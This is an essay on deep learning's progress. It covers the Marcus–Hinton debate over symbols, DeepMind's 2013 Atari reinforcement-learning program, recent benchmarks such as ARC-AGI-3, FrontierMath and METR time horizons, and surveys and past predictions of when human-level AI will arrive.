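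The gap closed quickly, and in February 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a verified score of 77.1 percent. The model's weights do not change while it works on a puzzle, so it has to find each rule by reasoning about the examples it is given. The score is strong evidence against a general inability to learn abstract relations from a few examples. It is weaker evidence that the model learns them the way people do, because the model may write thousands of words of working for a puzzle that a person solves at a glance.

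FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of unpublished research-level problems written by mathematicians, is a better test of long chains of inference. A computer can check the answer to each problem. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems. Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026, in an update addressing errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on this version and later solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI had then declared the tier saturated.

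The result needs some caution because OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, though Epoch AI kept some back. The test also grades only the final answer, so a program can get full credit even if its argument has a gap. Even so, a program could not get nearly all of these problems right by word association. The claim that deep networks had no obvious way of performing logical inferences was correct about what researchers knew in 2012, but it was a very poor guide to what the networks would be able to do.

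### Who gets the credit

Marcus's answer to results like these is that many of the leading systems are not pure neural networks, because they call on other programs. For example, Epoch AI's usual setup for FrontierMath lets a model write and run Python code, which is clearly symbol manipulation. In a July 2025 essay, Marcus argued that models which score better with such tools had accidentally vindicated the hybrid systems he had recommended for years.

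AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is a good example of what he means. A language model proposes steps in a proof, and Lean, an ordinary program that follows the rules of logic, checks each of them. The proofs that pass can be trusted, so the model can also learn from them. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and earned the equivalent of a silver medal.

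A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They worked in ordinary language, without a proof checker. This result is the closest to a direct comparison, and it is evidence against the view that a network needs a separate logical component to reason well. The newer models did try many lines of argument, which resembles the search in older AI programs, but those arguments were text the models had generated themselves.

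Deep-learning researchers also reply that a network that writes a program to do a sum is like a person using a calculator, which no one takes as a sign that the person can't think. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit more computation had repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. He counted search among the general methods, so on his view the success of a system that adds search is not evidence for hand-written rules. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that the real disagreement was over whether engineers must build in symbolic reasoning from the start or a system can learn it from experience.

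Marcus replied in the same magazine, Noema, with *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He noted that researchers had known since 1943 that one could wire neuron-like units to perform logic, but that Hinton had generally presented neural networks as a replacement for symbols. There is good evidence that Hinton did so. Marcus reported in Nautilus that Hinton, in a 2015 talk at Stanford, compared the belief in reasoning with formal symbols to the old belief that light needs an ether to travel through. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in Nature that year that new methods would have to "replace" rule-based manipulation of symbols. Anyone who holds them to those words can fairly object when a leading system includes a proof checker, which manipulates symbols by rules.

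Deciding who was right about the network itself is harder, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma applies again. Marcus can say that a network lacks symbols if it fails at a rule, and that it must have implemented them if it succeeds. Resolving this requires examining how the network works internally. In one of his early experiments, Marcus trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", and found that it could not complete "a blicket is a". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism in transformers that performs almost exactly this kind of completion. When a word recurs, the mechanism finds its earlier occurrence and predicts the word that followed it. After "a blicket is a", it finds the earlier "a" and predicts "blicket". It also works on random sequences of tokens.

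A transformer avoids the fault that Marcus identified because it uses the same weights at every position and copies whatever it finds there, so it does not have to learn the rule separately for each word. Language models also break rare words into familiar pieces, so "blicket" is never entirely new. This copying is an operation over a variable by Marcus's own definition, and he can reasonably say that the design of the transformer made it possible. But no engineer wrote the copying rule. The network learned it through backpropagation while being trained to predict text, which Marcus had doubted could happen.

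His expectation that deep learning would remain mainly a tool for perception has therefore proved wrong, while his advice to combine it with exact methods has held up well. A calculator multiplies numbers of any length without error, but Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, without outside tools, correctly multiplied only 59 percent of pairs of three-digit numbers. Models that write out their working at length now do much better, though an engineer who needs the right answer every time will still give the network a calculator.

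## Learning to play Atari games

A program that labels a photograph or answers a question responds once, and someone can mark that response right or wrong. People also have to act over time, and their actions change what they face next. In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues) described a deep network that learned to act this way by playing video games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The paper came from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following month.

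The Atari program used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. It was given the screen image, a list of joystick actions, the changes in the score and a signal when the game ended, but not the right move for any screen. The same design learned seven different games, whereas separate teams had built the networks that recognised traffic signs and ranked molecules.

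The one famous precedent was TD-Gammon, a program that had reached a superhuman level at backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself, using a network with one hidden layer. Attempts to repeat this with chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that the method suited only backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to try a wide range of positions.

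### From pixels to joystick moves

The console produced 60 pictures a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. DeepMind's program converted them to greyscale, shrank them and cropped them to 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacked the last four images, because a single picture of Pong cannot show which way the ball is moving.

The resulting 28,224 numbers went into a convolutional network, the type that had won the ImageNet contest. It had two layers of detectors, a layer of 256 ordinary units and one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allowed. The network had about 680,000 weights, compared with 60 million in the ImageNet winner.

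Each output estimates how much reward will follow if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, their total value is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount, is a number slightly below 1. To play, the program computes all the outputs and picks the action with the highest one.

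The difficulty is that nobody knows the true values, so there is nothing to compare the outputs with. The program gets round this by comparing each estimate with a slightly better informed one, made a step later. Suppose it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. Writing Q for the network's estimate, the target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′).

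Suppose the program moves the paddle left and gains 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 10. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network's old estimate for moving left was 9, it was 1.9 below the target. The program then uses backpropagation to slightly reduce the squared error, which is 3.61. A step that closed a tenth of the gap would raise the estimate to 9.19.

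Most of that target, 9.9 of the 10.9, is the network's own estimate. The estimates improve because real rewards keep entering the calculation and their effect spreads back to earlier steps. If a game gives 1 point at the end of a corridor, the program first learns that the last step is worth 1, then that the step before it is worth 0.99, and then that the one before that is worth 0.98.

Researchers already knew that combining this kind of update with a neural network could make the estimates grow without limit, and most had gone back to simpler, linear methods. Games made the problem harder because consecutive screens are nearly identical and the program's own moves determine which screens it learns from. If its current estimates favor moving left, for example, it will learn mostly about the left side of the screen.

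Mnih and colleagues tried to keep the program's estimates stable by storing its experience and replaying it. The program kept the last million frames in memory, each with the action taken, the reward and what came next. For every update it drew 32 of these at random, which mixed old and new situations from across the game and let it learn from the same event many times. They could not prove that this would work, but the estimates did not diverge in any of their experiments.

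The program also had to try moves that it did not yet rate highly. At first it chose every move at random. The share of random moves fell to a tenth over the first million frames and stayed there for the rest of training.

### The scores

The table compares the program's average score with those of random play, the better of two earlier reinforcement learning methods, and a human player. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the program's gain over random play as a percentage of the human's gain.

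| Game | Random | Earlier methods | DeepMind's program | Human | Share of human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

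The gains over earlier programs are impressive, especially because those programs had help interpreting the images. They treated each of the console's 128 colours separately, which nearly amounts to labelling the objects, because many games draw each kind of object in its own colour. Mnih and colleagues claimed the record on only six games, since a program that evolved its strategies had once scored 1,720 on Space Invaders and their own program's best score was 1,075.

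The human comparison is weaker. It rests on one expert player, who had spent about two hours on each game. Mnih and colleagues described the program as close to human level on Beam Rider, which is generous, since it scored 4,092 and the player scored 7,456. On the last three games, it scored far below the player. They explained that these games need a strategy that extends over a long time. In Seaquest, for instance, a submarine has to stop shooting and come up for air.

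### What "general" meant

Mnih and colleagues wrote that they wanted a single neural network agent that could learn as many of the games as possible. They used the same layers, learning method and settings for all seven games, but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights, so nothing learned in Breakout carried over to Pong. DeepMind stated plainly that it trained a separate network for each game when it published results for 49 games in Nature in 2015.

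The learning procedure was general, but each trained program could play only one game. This was still more generality than the contests had shown, and it was close to the single learning procedure that Ng hoped to find in the cortex. The procedure did need a small adjustment for Space Invaders. To save time, the program saw and acted on only every fourth frame, which made the game's lasers invisible because of the rate at which they blinked. The researchers changed the setting to every third frame for that game.

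### Practice, transfer and distant rewards

The program trained on 10 million frames per game. At 60 frames a second, that is 46 hours of play, or about 185 hours if the total excludes skipped frames, as DeepMind's 2015 count did. The human had two hours. The 2015 version trained on each game for about 38 days of playing time, which Brenden Lake and colleagues, in a widely read 2016 critique, took as a sign that it learned differently from people.

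The objection is sound, but the comparison somewhat favors people, because adults already know about balls, walls, ladders and keys when they start a new game. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that its objects were hard to recognize, and people took many times longer to finish it. Later programs also needed much less practice. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program that learns to predict how a game will unfold and uses those predictions to plan, slightly exceeded the median human benchmark across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

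Transfer was a more serious problem than slow learning, because it concerned what the network had learned. A player who understands that the paddle sends the ball back towards the bricks should play almost as well when the paddle is moved up a little. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Schema Networks*. They trained A3C, DeepMind's successor to its 2013 program, on ordinary Breakout, then changed the layout and gave it no further training. They worked at Vicarious, which had a rival method that learns explicit rules of cause and effect between objects. One of them, Dileep George, had co-founded Numenta. The table gives average scores.

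| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, told where objects are | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall across the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Marcus used this experiment in his 2018 critique of deep learning, but it does not show enough to support his argument. A3C had only 200,000 frames of training on the ordinary game, a fiftieth of what DeepMind had used in 2013, and Kansky and colleagues gave no score for A3C on that game. A3C may therefore have played badly even before they moved the paddle. The rival method also started from a list of objects and positions, so it did not have to find them in the picture.

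In another of their experiments, which is harder to dismiss, they trained both systems until they stopped improving, on a version of the game in which some colours of brick earned a point and others lost one. The colours were scattered in training. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other, so a player who knew which colours earned points would aim for the good side. A3C showed no preference for either side, so it had learned to hit bricks but not which colours to aim for. It averaged −3.8 points when given only the picture, while the rival method averaged 5.8.

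Distant rewards caused the most obvious failures. DeepMind's 2015 program scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to cross a room of ladders, ropes and a rolling skull before scoring anything. If success takes a particular sequence of ten moves with four choices each time, random play will find it about once in a million attempts. Until the program finds that sequence, every reward is 0 and every target is close to 0, so it has nothing to learn from.

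In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got substantially better results on two hard games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, by starting the program from points that human players had reached. The human play served much the same purpose as the hints in Gülçehre and Bengio's shape task.

Programs later managed without this help. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 program that succeeded on 57 Atari games by using a second controller to guide its learning. The program, DeepMind's Agent57, received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and adjusted how much it explored and how far ahead it looked. It passed the standard human benchmark on every game, including Montezuma's Revenge. It could learn from distant rewards, but it needed far more practice than earlier programs, with the hardest game taking nearly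 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. A successor in 2022 needed 390 million frames.

Agent57 still learned each game separately. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single network that used the same weights to play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. But it had learned mainly by copying recordings of specialised programs, so it was better evidence that one network could hold many skills than that it could learn a new one.

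### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of how well a program picks up new games. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with at most seven kinds of action. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them could finish it without having seen it before.

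The score depends on how many actions a program takes compared with people. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the program needs a actions, the program scores (h/a)² on that level. A program that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. The score therefore reflects how much experience of the game a program uses, and Atari programs had used a great deal. When the test came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5 percent.

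By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two very different scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, and the scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

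Comparisons between models should use the Standard harness, which is the same for everyone. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8 percent mixed the two harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same memory features tripled the earlier model's score. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, though, because the people who took the test did not lose their train of thought after every move.

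With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This answers the objection about practice, at least for learning a new game. It is also a strong reply to the objection about transfer, because the games were new and the private set is deliberately different from the published examples. Astra also wrote itself compact notes in a kind of improvised algebra, recording where objects were and which actions changed them. Kansky and colleagues thought a program would need explicit causal structure to carry its knowledge into a changed game. Astra's notes look a lot like such structure, though no one had built it into the program.

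Astra had learned an immense amount before it saw the first game, so its total experience was still far greater than a person's. Some of that experience may have been more similar to the test than anyone intended. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained on large numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. As evidence, it cites a Google model that used the tests' number code for colours even though the code was not in the prompt.

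OpenAI's president suggested that people might look back on Astra as the point when artificial general intelligence arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers disagreed. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra marked the arrival of AGI, and noted that its own games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, as the old Atari games mostly did.

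### Longer work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to employment. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, which is the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. Length here is the time a skilled person needs for the task, so the time horizon is not a measure of how long the system can work unattended.

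METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs the system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the system would complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Real results are less smooth. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

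The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. By May 2026 the best models had reached the upper limit of the scale, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, whereas a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A correction to the curve-fitting, which METR (2026) explained in March, had already lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,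 calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A task that takes a skilled person several hours has many steps, and the test scores only the result, so success at such tasks is good evidence against any general inability to work towards a distant goal. But METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security, and have answers that a program can check. METR found that systems did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* went further, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

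METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

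These failures suggest that distant reward is still a problem, but in different tasks. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models at coding and mathematics, where a computer can score an attempt within minutes. In Atari games, the score at least appeared on the screen eventually. Someone choosing a research direction may wait years to find out whether it was a good one, and may never learn what the alternatives would have produced.

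## Forecasts, surveys and the record of past predictions

People who forecast human-level AI may wait decades to learn whether they were right, but in 2013 some still named a year. Several of deep learning's strongest advocates expected human-level AI to take a long time, so forecasters' dates did not line up with their views on deep learning.

### Dates from 2012 to 2014

Kurzweil made the most definite forecast. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala quoted his "key (and consistent)" prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, 16 years after he started at Google. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was about as optimistic. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

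Ng had called deep learning the best shot at real AI, but in May 2013 he said that researchers still lacked the right algorithms and that real AI would "take decades". The month before, Hof had given a vaguer forecast in MIT Technology Review of years or decades, "if ever".

Hinton preferred short-term forecasts. Answering questions on Reddit in November 2014, he said he would be disappointed if in five years no program could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened in it. When the New Yorker asked him a year later about machines with human-level intelligence, he said "no sooner than 2070".

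It is harder to establish what LeCun and Bengio expected around 2013. LeCun was saying in 2017 that human-level AI was "decades" away, and Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that he had once expected it to take decades or even centuries. Bengio's recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast made at the time, although it fits the cautious tone of his papers from that period.

Marcus (2014), in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, gave no year and wrote only that AI able to read a newspaper as well as a person was "a long way away", which Ng could have agreed with. The widest disagreement was between Kurzweil and Legg on one side and nearly everyone else on the other, including the researchers whose progress had attracted Kurzweil to Google.

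### What 170 experts said in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used a short online questionnaire to try to find out what the field as a whole believed. Both were philosophers at Oxford, and Bostrom wanted the results for his book *Superintelligence*. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it put people off, and asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

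They asked in what year the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming no major disruption held science back. The table gives the median answers.

| Group and date of invitation | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
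| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, April 2013 | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors, May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The average answer for the 50 percent mark was 2081, four decades later than the median. A few very late answers can cause such a gap. If five people say 2030, 2040, 2040, 2050 and 2300, the median is 2040 but the average is 2092. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and Müller and Bostrom left out the seven people who said the chance would never reach 50 percent.

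Their question about methods is more relevant to deep learning. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to such a machine, and respondents could tick as many of 17 options as they liked. These are some of the results.

| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from brain research | 42.0% |
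| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Neural networks came fourth, with nearly twice the support of logic-based systems. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine separate components for jobs such as memory, perception and reasoning, received slightly more support and were the closest option to what Marcus recommended. In the months after the ImageNet victory, most of these experts did not pick neural networks as a leading contributor, but no rival approach had much more support.

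The percentages for all 17 options add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Someone who ticked neural networks was therefore probably not claiming that they would be enough on their own. Many respondents may have ticked all three ingredients of the ImageNet victory (neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets), but the published percentages do not show how many did.

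About 30 people said that no method would ever contribute, which is hard to reconcile with only seven saying that the chance would never reach 50 percent. Müller and Bostrom had put little weight on the list of options, which they included partly to make people think about what the goal would require before naming a year. They found no relation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

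### How selection and wording change the date

The 2040 median depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. Attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, who usually think the goal is worth working on, gave 72 of the 170 replies. The medians of the other three groups fall between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the two conferences, where response rates were highest, and they counted anyone in two groups once in each.

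Those who did not reply could matter even more. Of the 100 most cited authors, 29 answered, and about half of them gave a date before 2050. Depending on the views of the other 71, the share of the whole group expecting such a machine before 2050 could be anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent. Either extreme would require all 71 to agree, which is unlikely, but the replies alone cannot rule it out.

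Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 nonrespondents by personal email and got three more answers. These gave no sign that nonrespondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter, and people who give in to a personal email may think differently from those who refuse on principle. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, considered strong sampling bias a problem with most surveys of this kind.

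A question's wording can change the forecast date more than the selection of respondents does. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, asked some of them when machines would outperform people at every possible task and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

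It is hard to defend both dates, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. When people read about occupations, they may think of how slowly society adopts technology, although the question was about feasibility. They may also picture a particular surgeon or teacher and find it harder to imagine a machine in that person's place. In either case, many respondents do not seem to have a settled forecast before they read the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that optimists about the field are overrepresented.

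### The argument from hype

Marcus and LeCun both warned that the excitement of 2013 resembled earlier episodes that had ended badly. In a kind of open letter to the media that year, LeCun wrote that AI had "'died' about four times in five decades because of hype". He said researchers had made wild claims to impress investors or funding agencies, failed to deliver, and faced a backlash. He counted two such episodes for neural networks, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s.

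In the New Yorker on January 1, 2014, Marcus responded to a front-page New York Times story about "brainlike" computers that learn from experience. He pointed out that Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 was based on the same idea, and that the Times had announced it under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had read the new story and written to him: "We're back in 1985!"

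LeCun was trying to protect deep learning from claims it could not meet, since another backlash would cost his field its funding. Marcus used the same history of failed predictions to suggest that deep learning itself might disappoint. The history supports LeCun's advice to journalists quite well, but whether it supports Marcus depends on what people had predicted and why they were wrong.

### What earlier forecasters had predicted

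Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the dated predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. A third of the expert predictions (21) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, as did 13 of the non-expert predictions.

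They also tested a popular joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 placed AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the predictions did not support the joke.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI. People develop reliable judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala added that effort is easier to predict than insight. Engineers can estimate how long a chip will take to build, but mathematicians seldom say when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. A forecast based on growing computer power therefore works only if no new idea is needed,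 and many forecasters had not argued for that assumption.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predict no differently from anybody else, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, Kurzweil appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

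Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. The share that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 percent for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The data were very sparse, but the cluster at about twenty years seems to be real, and much weaker among other AI researchers than among futurists and people working on AGI.

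Armstrong and Sotala also thought it damning that 15 failed predictions showed much the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only short forecasts could have failed by 2012. Nobody could yet have disproved a 1970 forecast that AI would take a century, for example. The predictions were also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70 percent of a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people interviewed by a single blogger.

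Muehlhauser, who was advising a foundation on AI, went back to the original statements and concluded that later writers often exaggerate the early hype. One famous example is a 1970 Life magazine article that attributed to Minsky a promise of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also described a Stanford robot as able to explore the moon alone for months, but the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

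Another often-quoted prediction is from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexible movement or dealing with others face to face. This makes the prediction less absurd as economics, but he was still wrong that machines would be technically capable of all this work by 1980.

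Other researchers certainly were too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. But a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists suggests that such optimists were a minority. Only 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while the largest group, 42 percent, thought it would take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

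The boom of the 1980s also gives the argument from hype less support than it seems to. In Muehlhauser's reading, its promoters were mostly selling expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's hand-written rules to a narrow task, and few of them promised human-level AI. Researchers were also among the first to worry about inflated expectations, and they introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of the boom, to warn one another. Expert systems relied on symbol manipulation, so Marcus could not count their disappointing results against neural networks.

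### Whether old failures count against a new method

An example with invented numbers shows what a history of false alarms can establish. Suppose that 10 in every 100 new AI methods would lead to human-level AI, and that researchers get excited about 9 of those 10 but also about 54 of the other 90. The chance that a method they are excited about would lead to human-level AI is then 9 in 63, or about 14 percent. If they got excited about the same 9 but only 4 or 5 of the other 90, the chance would be about 67 percent.

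If people have often been excited about nothing, their excitement is weak evidence. In the example, it raises the chance only from 10 to 14 percent, but it does not reduce the chance. The articles of 2012 and 2013, on both sides of the debate, should therefore have persuaded readers of very little.

Past failures could still lower the starting estimate if deep learning shared the faults of earlier methods. By 2012 the obstacles that had stopped neural networks in the 1960s and again in the 1990s had gone or were shrinking, so those two failures were not good reasons to expect a third. But no earlier system had managed common sense, and nobody in 2013 could show that deep learning would. Marcus's doubts about language and reasoning were a better argument than his appeal to past failures, because deep learning had not yet overcome those problems.

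A complaint from 1984 shows how badly comparisons with earlier AI booms can mislead. Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI pioneer, objected that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. Almost exactly the same was true of deep learning in 2013. Backpropagation and convolution dated from the 1980s, and Dileep George told MIT Technology Review that at least 80 percent of recent progress in AI came from more computer power. Someone who inferred from the 1984 complaint that the expert systems boom would not last would have been right, but the same inference about deep learning in 2013 would have been badly wrong.

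Dreyfus's case also supports judging predictions by the reasons given for them rather than by track records. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the AI of the day, but came to think it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had mostly ignored or misrepresented it. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five case studies, including Dreyfus's critique and Kurzweil's forecasts. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than bare judgement.

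### Surveys up to 2026

In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date of human-level AI has moved earlier. If human-level AI were always twenty years away, the date would instead get a year later every year. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round, gives the year by which researchers saw an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. The largest jump followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers were probably responding to what they had seen models do. But 18 years is also in the middle of the range that forecasters have always favoured.

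The AI Impacts survey still had the weaknesses of earlier surveys. It invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. The forecast date for full automation of all occupations was 2098, still 56 years later than the date for all tasks, and the organisers could not fully explain the gap. They also thought the survey underrepresented people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

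That last problem may push the dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Company researchers see new models first, but they also have more to gain if others believe progress will be fast, so including more of them would not necessarily make a survey more accurate.

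The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions. Its strict definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

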